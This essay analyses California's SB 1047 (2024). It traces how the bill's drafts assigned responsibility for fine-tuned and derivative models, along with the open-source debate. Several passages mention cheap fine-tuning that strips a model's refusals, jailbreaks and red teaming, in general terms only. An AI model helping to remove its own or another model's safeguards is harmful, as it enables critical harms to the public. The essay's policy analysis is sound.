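# Who Answers for a Fine-Tuned Model: Derivative Models and Fine-Tuning Thresholds in California's SB 1047

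## SB 1047 and the question of who answers for a modified model

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it or work for its passage. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

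If a company releases a model, someone else modifies it, and the modified version helps cause a disaster, which of the two had the legal duty to prevent it? SB 1047's drafters gave four different answers between February and August. To follow them, a reader needs to know a little about how people make and modify models.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A model of this kind is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Before training, the weights are close to random. During initial training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text in small fragments called tokens, compares the model's prediction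 of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The person or company that carries out this first, expensive training run is the original developer.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually far less than the original training used. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Someone else might fine-tune the same model on a few thousand examples of obedient answers to dangerous requests, so that it stops refusing them. Anyone who fine-tunes another developer's model is a modifier.

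Under SB 1047, someone could modify a model without changing its weights. The bill's broader term, "post-training modification," also covered giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software.

How much of this a stranger can do depends on how a company releases the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. If they sell fine-tuning, they run it on their own machines and can inspect the data or refuse the job. Other companies publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on private hardware and change it, and the publisher cannot recall the copies. People arguing about SB 1047 mostly called such models "open source". The first version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined an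 open-source model as one that is freely available and that others may freely modify and redistribute.

### Counting compute

The bill sorted models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training them. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

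Parameters here are the model's weights. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and another four to work out how to correct the weights. The estimate suits models that use all their weights on every token. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the parameter count should include only the active weights.

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. Fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens, which is plenty for many specialised purposes, takes 6 × 10^12 × 10^8, or 6 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 1/170,000 of the compute used in the original run.

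The example sits just above 10^26 because models over that threshold were "covered models", whose developers had duties under the bill. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) that the threshold matched the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report training runs of that size to the federal government. The Commerce Department could adjust the federal threshold, and from 2027 California's Government Operations Agency could adjust the state's, as Inside Global Tech noted.

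Besides setting a compute threshold, the February text of SB 1047 covered models that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained on 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The California Legislature's June 5 text dropped the performance test and required that the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud rates. A developer can work out both the amount of compute and its cost in advance, which matters because the bill's first duties fall due before training begins. The drafters used these two numbers as stand-ins for what a model might be able to do, though neither measures danger directly.

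### What a developer had to do

The bill's duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the final text defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did the same; and other harms of comparable gravity. Ordinary harms from AI, such as those from a biased hiring tool or a defamatory chatbot, were not covered.

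Before initial training, the developer of a covered model had to protect it against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and let the Attorney General see the redacted parts on request.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, release was unlawful. No official had to approve a model before release. Afterward, the developer had to provide a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, undergo a yearly outside audit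 from 2026, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

The Attorney General would enforce the bill through civil suits. For a violation that caused death, injury or property loss, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, not counting damages. Earlier drafts would have given much of the oversight to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and would have exempted developers from most duties if they could certify at the start that a model had no hazardous capability.

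Two of these duties, the shutdown capability and incident reporting, covered modified copies only where the developer controlled them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis (2024) emphasizes this limit, stating that the models open-source users download would contain no "immutable kill switch". However, a developer's tests had to account for post-training modifications, and its safeguards had to address harm from both the model itself and modified copies, including those outside the developer's control.

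### Where responsibility can sit

The difficulty begins with that last requirement. An original developer spends more than $100 million, employs safety staff, and has an address where the Attorney General can serve papers, while a modifier may be one person with rented hardware who may live anywhere. But only the modifier knows the purpose of the modification, and the original developer usually learns of the change late or never.

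A law can leave responsibility with the original developer, as SB 1047 did until June. Supporters advertised this as a protection for everyone downstream. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the campaign's website, said that developers of derivative models would have no new duties. Under this approach, the modifier has no duties under the statute, though existing law still applies. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited California's general rule that people answer for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care. The original developer must anticipate how others will modify the model, try the likely modifications itself or pay experts to try them, and judge the model by the worst result. The February text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The developer of an open-weight model must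 do this testing before publication because it cannot recall the weights afterwards.

The argument for this arrangement is that it puts the duty on the party that decides whether to release dangerous weights, at the time of that decision. The argument is weakest when the danger comes from the modification. If someone spends a large sum teaching a harmless model to design pathogens, the original developer answers for an ability it did not create and may not have been able to predict.

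If responsibility moved entirely to the modifier, whoever changed the model last would have to test it, write the protocol and hire the auditor, and the original developer's duties would end once the model passed into other hands. No version of SB 1047 went this far. Such a rule seems fair in the pathogen case. It works badly when the model already had the dangerous ability and the modifier only removed the refusals. A hobbyist who spent a weekend on the change would take on duties written for a company with a nine-figure budget, while the company that built the ability would have none. Enforcement would also be harder, because the Attorney General would have to pursue people who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

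From June onward, the drafters tried to divide responsibility according to how much a model had been modified. The original developer stays responsible until the modification passes a threshold, at which point the modifier becomes a developer with every duty described above. Anyone making a smaller modification is free of the statute, while anyone making a larger one has to plan for it before they begin. The original developer still has to foresee cheap changes, but not very expensive ones. It could not use a licence to shift its remaining liability to users, because the final text voided contract terms that did this in exchange for access to a model.

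The drafters chose compute as the unit for this line. The June 20 threshold was 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, which would take about five trillion tokens for the trillion-weight model above. The 100-million-token job falls short by a factor of 50,000, whether its purpose is to read clinical notes or to strip out safeguards. Because compute doesn't measure the purpose of fine-tuning, the original developer still answers for the removal of safeguards when it takes little compute, as under the February text.

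### The twelve versions

The legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, from introduction to the enrolled copy that went to the governor. California committees often pass a bill "as amended", and the agreed changes then appear in the next printed version a few days later.

Through the spring, the bill's term for a modified copy was "derivative model". Its definition is the same in the California Legislature's April 8 and April 16 texts as in February, and it was still in the bill when the full Senate approved it 32 to 1 on May 21. That version had no threshold for modifiers. The Assembly added the thresholds later. The first, on June 5, was 25 percent of the compute used to train the original model. The June 20 version replaced it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and introduced the term "covered model derivative". A July summary by another law firm, Foley & Lardner's *California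 Dreamin'* (2024), still gave the June 20 figure. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the campaign's website, announced the $10 million minimum that entered the text four days later. The California Legislature's August 22 text has the same rule on modified models as the enrolled version. The Senate first voted on the thresholds on August 29, when it accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9.

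| Version (2024) | Votes before the next version | Rule on modified models |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, introduced | None | Every derivative stays with the original developer |
| March 20 | Senate Judiciary, 9–0 | Unchanged |
| April 8 | None | Unchanged |
| April 16 | Senate Governmental Organization, 11–0 | Unchanged |
| April 30 | Senate Appropriations, 5–0 | No net change from April 16 to May 16 |
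| May 16 | Full Senate, 32–1 | Same as February |
| June 5 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, 8–0 | No longer a derivative if fine-tuning exceeds 25 percent of original compute |
| June 20 | Assembly Judiciary, 9–1 | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning |
| July 3 | Assembly Appropriations, 11–3 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP line remains |
| August 19 | None | Fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
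| August 22 | Full Assembly, 48–16; Senate concurrence, 30–9 | Compute and cost conditions both apply |
| September 3, enrolled | None; veto on September 29 | Same as August 22 |

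## February to May 2024: every derivative stays with the original developer

The February text of SB 1047 defined a derivative model as an AI model that derives from another one, such as "a modified or unmodified copy" or a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model".

The definition is broad. It covers a model that someone downloads and runs unchanged, a general model that a hospital fine-tunes on clinical notes, and the same general model when a company puts it behind a booking form. It sets no numerical threshold, and because of the word "entirely", a model whose training starts from someone else's weights remains a derivative however long the new training goes on.

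The same text defines a developer as a person who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. It excludes five kinds of party: platforms that sell tools for building and running models, platforms that supply AI infrastructure, computing clusters, application developers using "sourced models", and end-users. The drafters did not define "sourced". The hospital probably counts as an application developer. Someone who fine-tunes a model and republishes the weights probably doesn't, because that person has created a model and offers it to others as a model.

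A fine-tuner who republished weights therefore had to rely on another word in the text, "nonderivative". A copy keeps the original's training history, so a copy of a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP is itself a covered model. Without a limit, everyone who fine-tuned such a model would have had to write a safety protocol. The drafters avoided this by limiting the main duties to a covered model "that is not a derivative model". This limit applies to the protocol, the shutdown capability, the capability tests, the safeguards before release and the annual certificate.

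Industry associations opposing the bill seem to have overlooked this restriction. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they complained that the definition of a covered model "scopes in any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". The definition did cover such fine-tuning, but the bill's main duties did not apply to it. Two lesser provisions lacked the restriction and required developers to report safety incidents affecting a covered model and to publish their prices if they sold access to it. On a strict reading, both could have applied to a fine-tuner who counted as a developer, so the supporters' summary that makers of derivatives would have no new duties was slightly too broad.

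### What the spring amendments changed

The Senate's amendments changed some of the surrounding provisions but neither definition. The middle column below combines the amendments of March 20 and April 8.

| Provision | February 7 | April 8 | April 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative model | Copy, modified or not, or combination with other software | Same | Same |
| Developer | Anyone who creates, owns or has responsibility for a model, with five exclusions | Same | Same |
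| Fine-tuning | Training a previously trained model on new data | Training on new data after initial training ends | Same |
| Finding of no hazardous capability | "Positive safety determination"; developer must consider it | Adds relief for good-faith errors | "Limited duty exemption"; developer may seek it |
| Tests for modification | Fine-tuning by outside experts and other post-training modifications | Same | Adds use of the model to modify or create other models |
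| Joint and several liability for penalties | Express clause | Same | Deleted |

The new testing requirement in the California Legislature's April 16 text gave the original developer more to test. The developer's tests already had to cover what other people might do to the model, and now they also had to cover how people might use it, such as to modify a model or build another covered model with a hazardous capability.

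The deleted clause concerned joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole of an award from any one of several responsible parties, in practice the one with money. Wiener explained the deletion at an April 23 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024). He told senators that existing law already provided for joint and several liability, and that he did not want the bill to look like an attempt to override it. The April 16 text also preserved all rights and remedies under existing law, so a victim could still have sued an original developer and a modifier together under the ordinary rules.

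### What the original developer owed for other people's versions

The original developer's responsibility for derivatives began before training. Its safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would neither produce a covered model with a hazardous capability nor enable anyone to produce a derivative with one, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from such a capability. "Reasonable assurance" is an auditing term for high but not absolute confidence. The protocol also had to describe how the tests would incorporate fine-tuning by outside experts. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could cause a critical harm with the model or a derivative of it.

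Before release, the developer also had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop people from using a derivative's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, or from using the original to make a derivative that caused one. It had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that others could trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm to the model and the user responsible. It also had to provide "reasonable requirements to developers of derivative models" to prevent critical harm.

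Those requirements are the closest the Senate drafts came to putting a safety obligation on a modifier. The original developer would have imposed the obligation, presumably through a licence or terms of service. A modifier who ignored the terms would not have violated the bill, so the Attorney General could not have sued them under it. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers could cut off a customer who broke the terms, but the publisher of an open-weight model would have to identify the modifier before it could enforce them.

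At the April 23 hearing, Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill made developers liable for failing to block every conceivable harmful use, even when third parties jailbreak a model (get around its safeguards). Wiener replied, "we're not asking for perfection," according to the CalMatters transcript. The bill's text mostly supports him, since it called for reasonable safeguards and forbade release only when the remaining risk was unreasonable. However, it did not say how much work by other people the original developer had to anticipate.

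### The limited duty exemption

A developer could avoid most of these duties by qualifying for what the April 16 text calls a limited duty exemption. To qualify, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications. Only nonderivative models could receive the exemption, but derivatives didn't need it.

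Because a model can't be tested before it is trained, a developer could claim the exemption if it expected the new model to score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and to have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model below the bill's threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a model that already had the exemption. The comparison did not separately measure how easily each model could be made dangerous through modification.

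The industry associations called the original version of this rule a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model to test it. The committee replied in its analysis that the bill only required a developer to determine whether it could make the finding. The committee thought that most developers probably could not make the finding before training, and that they could then go ahead under a safety protocol. The April 16 amendments made this clearer by changing "shall determine" to "may determine".

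The second opportunity came after training, when the developer ran the tests in its protocol. The allowance for modification mattered here because cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so the developer would have to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability even without them. A developer that could show this would certify the result to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury and could then publish the weights without the remaining safeguards.

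A developer that claimed the exemption in good faith before training but turned out to be wrong remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the release date, another developer of a comparable model or one of several public and standard-setting bodies had identified it. This rule would have made it harder for the Attorney General to blame a developer for a fine-tuning method invented a year after release.

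### Why the drafters left modifiers out

Neither the February bill nor the 38-page Judiciary Committee analysis gives an explicit reason for exempting modifiers. The reason has to be inferred from what Wiener and the sponsors wrote about the duties in general.

Wiener told the committee that average performance rises predictably with training compute, but performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models of early 2024 had used about 10^25 FLOP, and tests had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Nobody could predict what a model ten times larger would be able to do, so he thought it prudent to test such models before release. The company that trains a model is best placed to test it because it has the model first.

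The original developer can also afford the tests. Encode Justice put the cost of training a covered model at $100 million or more and wrote that the bill would not burden smaller startups or the businesses and academics who use AI tools. Wiener promised "zero new duties" for most AI startups and for everyone who builds applications. He said the bill's duties were modelled on what leading developers already did. At the April hearing he gave the example of red teaming, in which a company brings in outsiders to test a model and try to "change it into something problematic". A company with a safety staff can commission that work once for a model that thousands of people will later modify, and it would make little sense for each of them to repeat it.

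Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was worried about market power. It told the committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, which put independent startups at a disadvantage. It saw the bill's rules on fair and transparent pricing as the remedy, but an exemption for people who build on existing models serves the same purpose.

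Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the exemption would instead discourage new companies from training their own models, because it favoured the largest companies' models and anything built on them. The group also complained, correctly, that the different treatment "is not rationalized in the legislative text". The reply from Wiener, the bill's author, as the committee printed it, did not give a reason for the difference. He repeated that startups and application developers would have no new duties. That is a good reason to exempt small companies, but the bill exempted derivatives, and whether a model is a derivative depends on what it was built from, not on the size of the company that modified it. The two exemptions have the same result as long as modifiers are much smaller than the companies whose models they modify, but not when a modifier has $100 million to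 spend.

### Retraining without limit

Several of the bill's supporters noticed this defect during the spring. Suppose one company trains a model on 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. A second company downloads them and trains for another 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so the first company has contributed only about 9 percent of the total compute. Under the Senate drafts, the result would still be a modified copy, and so a derivative model. The second company would have no duty to test it or write a protocol for it, and the first would have been required to put safeguards in place against it before publishing the weights.

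The state could have found out who had retrained a model. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity and business purpose of any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, and to give those records to the Attorney General on request. But the company that did the retraining would have had no safety duties for the state to enforce.

The result is stranger if the original model is small. Suppose someone publishes a model trained on 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the bill's threshold, and a large company trains it further with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The company's model would be covered, but it would also be a derivative, because the definition included derivatives of any AI model, covered or not. The company would therefore escape the main duties. Critics feared that the publisher of the small model would be responsible instead, and the bill's awkward wording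 gave this fear some support, because it placed the duties before release on "a developer of the nonderivative version of the covered model". The more natural reading is that the publisher owed nothing because it never had a covered model. On that reading, nobody had to test the new model, and a company could avoid the law by starting from almost any public weights, even if they saved it hardly any work.

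The missing limit could also make the exemption unusable, because "posttraining modification" included any amount of additional training. Read literally, the bill required the developer of a harmless model to rule out the possibility that someone else would spend a large sum to make it dangerous, even though no test could show this.

The supporters who raised these problems did not expect a court to accept such results. Judges had some room to avoid them, since the developer's duty was to exclude hazards "reasonably" and courts were to construe the act liberally under the February version to carry out its purposes. That room was less help to a company deciding whether to publish a model that cost $100 million, because the company would have to decide before any court had ruled. Nobody at the April 23 hearing raised the question.

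The supporters' main remedy was a cutoff. One supporter proposed that a model should stop being a derivative once a new developer used, or planned to use, more than 25 percent of the original training compute on it, or more than 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. The new developer would then take on every duty for that version, and the original developer would have none. The same supporter also suggested 10 and 50 percent as possible cutoffs. For the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model above, 25 percent is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The 10^26 FLOP limit would be the lower of the two only for models trained on more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

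A second supporter also chose 25 percent but wanted to count money as well as compute, because a company can improve a model by spending heavily on better data, which may need little extra compute. A model would therefore also lose derivative status if the new developer spent more than 25 percent of the original training cost. The supporter conceded that this might be too hard to track. More usefully, the proposal also limited the original developer's tests to modifications below the same threshold. The supporter would have accepted a lower testing limit of 2 percent, expecting that a model that stays safe after 2 percent more training will usually stay safe after 25 percent. The tests could also ignore techniques that did not appear within two years.

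A compute cutoff does not address combinations of models. If one developer publishes a safe model, another publishes a dangerous one, and a third person combines them using little compute, the result is a derivative of both. Supporters therefore proposed amending the definition of a hazardous capability. Under the drafts, the test was whether a harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to "a covered model". The revised test would consider how difficult the harm would be for someone who still had access to covered models known to be safe. The developer of the safe model would then have a defence, because the third person could have used another safe model instead.

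According to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news article from shortly before the June amendments, Wiener argued that a developer would not be liable for its model's effects if someone else had significantly fine-tuned it, and he promised amendments to make that clear. The bill the Senate passed on May 21 did not distinguish significant fine-tuning from any other kind.

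## What open-source developers objected to, and how supporters replied

The supporters who proposed a cutoff were thinking of large companies. Open-source developers worried more about the ordinary case, in which thousands of strangers make small changes to a published model and the company that published it is responsible for all of them. Their objections began in April and grew louder after the Senate vote on May 21. In July Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". By August the drafters had rewritten several of the disputed provisions, but some critics were still attacking the old wording.

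### Answering for strangers

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) raised the objection early, in a letter to legislators on the March 20 text that it summarised on April 3. It complained that the bill ignored the AI "value chain", meaning everyone who handles a model between the first training run and the final use. It said a developer could be liable for uses it had no control over, which would make it harder to publish weights. The Chamber thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. In May, when the Senate Appropriations Committee had the April 30 text, an industry coalition repeated the argument in a letter posted on the website of the software trade group SIIA (2024).

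CalChamber also objected to the duty to report safety incidents. The March text counted "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a covered model as an incident without defining "unsafe". The Chamber argued that the duty would force a publisher to monitor everyone who used its weights. The drafters addressed the objection in the June 5 text by limiting the duty to the developer's own model and to derivatives in its custody, control or possession. They also removed the phrase about unsafe behavior.

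The harder problem was the duty to prevent harm from derivatives. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI and co-wrote an influential early paper on fine-tuning language models, gave an example on June 17, when the June 5 text with its 25 percent line was in print. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) compared the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B with a version that other people had fine-tuned for about 0.03 percent of the original training time. The original model's answer to a question about detention camps in Xinjiang called them a lie, while the fine-tuned version's answer described the detention of an estimated one million or more people. The 25 percent line was more than 800 times the amount of training that had reversed the answer, so under the bill the original developer would have been responsible for the new behaviour.

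Howard concluded that nobody could show an open-weight model to be safe before release, because anyone could change its behaviour in a few hours on one modest computer. His example supports a narrower claim, since the model had presumably learned about the camps in its original training, and fine-tuning changed what it wrote about them. Removing a model's refusals is the same kind of change, but teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks may take far more work.

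The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) shared some of his doubt. In its June 18 analysis, the committee wrote that it was "not clear" that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it as much as the new thresholds allowed.

In late July the journalist Timothy Lee applied the same reasoning to Meta, in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta had just published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That was less than half the bill's threshold, but Meta's next model might well be covered. Meta trains its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and bombs, but it probably can't stop others from removing those refusals with further training. The July 3 version of the bill still required "reasonable assurance" that neither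 the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lee thought a cautious legal department might decide that the only way to comply was to keep the weights private.

Many people besides Meta had a stake in that decision. Meta told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that developers had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times since April. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that startups that could not afford to train a large model feared Meta would close off its next one. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. It added that safety researchers, who rely on open weights to study how models work, would also lose access.

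Wiener (2024) gave his main reply in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* on May 20, the day before the Senate vote. He wrote that developers had to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of catastrophe, not eliminate it. A developer whose tests found no extremely hazardous capability would be "in the clear", and one whose tests found one could still release the model with reasonable precautions. He had rejected three harsher proposals: automatic liability for damage, a state licence for each release, and a right for members of the public to sue. He also pointed out that California law already required every developer to take reasonable care, so an injured person could already sue over a model of any size. He argued that the bill would at least make clearer to developers what reasonable care meant.

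The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) disputed this last point in an August 2 letter on the July 3 text. a16z (2024) argued that existing liability was limited because contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. But the victim of a chemical attack has usually signed no contract with the developer, and the loss is not purely economic. The firm made a stronger argument when it listed what existing law did not require, such as written protocols, outside audits and penalties tied to the cost of compute.

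One fear came from misreading the bill. In a June letter, the startup incubator Y Combinator and roughly 140 startups wrote that developers "often cannot predict all possible applications of their models". The signatories, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, because the bill required certifications under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024) answered on July 1, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury. In August a16z replied that company officers would still have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk. That might make them write long, defensive certificates, but an honest mistake would still not be a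 crime.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open models and software, wrote to Wiener on August 8 with a more careful version of the main objection. They supported the bill's goals but objected that the July text required a developer to name specific tests, and specific results, that would give reasonable assurance about its model. They doubted that any developer acting in good faith could do this for derivatives. The bill's only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty, and they asked the Legislature to define the term with the help of open-source developers, academics and businesses.

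A better definition would have helped developers whose tests had found nothing alarming much more than developers whose models had a dangerous ability. Under the rule on "reasonable safeguards", a company that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers had a way to release it, because the company can filter requests and watch for suspicious customers. A company that publishes the weights had hardly any way to release such a model, because its main safeguard is the model's refusals, which other people can remove.

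Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, accepted this result. If the bill stopped a release, he told Lee, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". Lee thought this made sense for a threat to human survival but much less sense for ordinary risks. He also could not tell whether a company could defend a release by pointing to its benefits, such as the same model helping many more people to find and fix security holes. The bill forbade only "unreasonable" risks, which left room for such a defence, but it did not specify whether benefits counted.

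Redrafting could not have settled this, because any version of the law had to either allow or forbid companies to publish weights that a stranger could cheaply make dangerous. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times in August that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted the law to spread responsibility along the development process according to technical feasibility and the effect on end users. CalChamber wanted responsibility to rest with the malicious user, who was already liable under existing law. But spreading the bill's duties further would also have put some of them on people who modify or deploy models, many of whom are the startups and researchers the critics wanted to protect.

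### Motors, word processors and trucks

Other critics thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. Howard (2024) compared a model to a word processor, calculator or web browser in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, his April 29 comment on the April 16 text. He argued that the maker of such a tool can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm, and that if the law made toolmakers liable anyway, only big businesses with good lawyers would make tools.

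Andrew Ng, a pioneer of machine learning, used the electric motor as an example in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, which also appeared in The Batch (2024) on June 5. He argued that if motor makers had to answer for every harmful use, they would close down or make only tiny motors. That might prevent some guided bombs, but the public would also lose blenders, electric vehicles and dialysis machines. An inspector can judge whether a blender is safe, but not by examining its motor. Ng concluded that safety is a property of applications, a point he credited to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, held the same view. After the Senate vote, DailyAI's *Proposed California bills could be disastrous for AI development* quoted him as saying, "Regulators should regulate applications, not technology."

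In June, Howard turned this principle into a proposal. He distinguished releasing a model (handing over its weights and code) from deploying it (running it in a system that takes inputs and affects something). Because weights do nothing until someone runs them, he wanted the bill to cover "systems" instead of models, add up the compute of all the models in a system, and not regulate release.

Howard also thought the existing definition already supported this view. It described an AI model as a system that infers how to generate outputs that can influence its environment. On his reading, a model trained only to predict the next word did not qualify, so the bill would miss nearly all large models. He later added a note that, according to the Assembly's privacy committee, the definition had originally been meant for systems. A court would probably still have rejected his reading, because the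 bill sorted models by training compute. Howard himself estimated that more than 99 percent of that compute goes into the initial training he thought the definition left out.

Wiener answered the tool argument by saying that the bill covered only what he called marginal risk. He wrote in May that a search engine can already explain how to make a bomb, but that designing a new biological weapon and a plan to deploy it is different. The Senate text reflected this by requiring that the harm be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The word processor is therefore a poor comparison. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face used it again in August with the example of a ransom note, which is not a critical harm and which a criminal can write by hand.

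Lee's comparison with trucks was better. A truck full of fertiliser and diesel fuel makes a bomb, and the truck itself makes the attack easier. If manufacturers had to certify that nobody would use their trucks this way, they might be unable to sell any. A supporter can reply that the bill required a judgement about unreasonable risk, which is less than a guarantee. They can add that a manufacturer knows fairly well what a truck can do, while the developer of a much larger model does not know what it can do until someone tests it. This reply depends on the belief that some future model will be far more dangerous than a truck. Wiener admitted that he did not know whether one would be. He wrote that current models lacked such dangerous abilities, that the next generation probably would too, and that perhaps no frontier model would ever have them, in which case developers would have to do little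 more than test.

The two sides also disagreed about whether regulation should begin before a model's release or at deployment. a16z noted that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and that regulation usually begins when a product reaches consumers. A rule on deployment works well when the deployer is a hospital or a bank, but someone who downloads a model to build a weapon is also deploying it and is unlikely to comply. Howard conceded that a later developer could always remove the safeguards from open-source software, and that regulation "can't actually control what people do". Supporters saw this as the reason to act before release.

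A narrower form of the objection did depend on the bill's wording. *Block SB 1047*, a From the New World essay on the Senate text, warns that a developer would be liable if its model wrote an ordinary email and a criminal added a link to malware, because the definition of a derivative included a model combined with other software. The Senate text's "significantly more difficult" condition would probably have prevented that liability, since criminals can write their own emails.

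The committee's June amendments removed that condition. The committee thought it was too broad because the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the law, since the maker could have stabbed people just as easily without the robot. It proposed instead an exception for harms caused by information that was publicly accessible anyway. This change made the objection a little stronger, because a newly written email is not obviously public information. The committee called its solution imperfect, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

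Sympathetic readers also found the drafting loose. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a developer would have to trust a judge to reject an absurd reading of one passage in the spring text, and that the law should probably be clearer. He was also puzzled by the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, since a developer can only test the model afterwards.

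### The shutdown dispute

The argument over "full shutdown" changed more than any other as the bill was amended. The term determined which copies of a model a developer had to be able to switch off.

| Text | What the developer had to be able to stop | Copies held by strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 5 | The model and all copies and derivatives, on computers held by "a person" | Included on a literal reading |
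| June 5 | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster | Possibly included if they ran on a large cluster |
| June 20 | Training of a covered model, a covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Excluded |

The bill defined a "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental organisation. Read literally, the spring drafts therefore required a developer to be able, before training began, to stop a copy running on a stranger's laptop. A company that publishes weights has no such control. If it built a remote switch into the software, a user with the code could remove the switch.

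Wiener read the definition differently. In his May letter he wrote that the duty applied only while a model remained in the developer's possession, and was therefore easier on open-source developers than on closed ones. The definition gave him some support, because it also mentioned computers "remotely provided by agreement", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of machines that one company owned or rented. But they had written "a person" where they meant the developer, so the critics' reading was fair.

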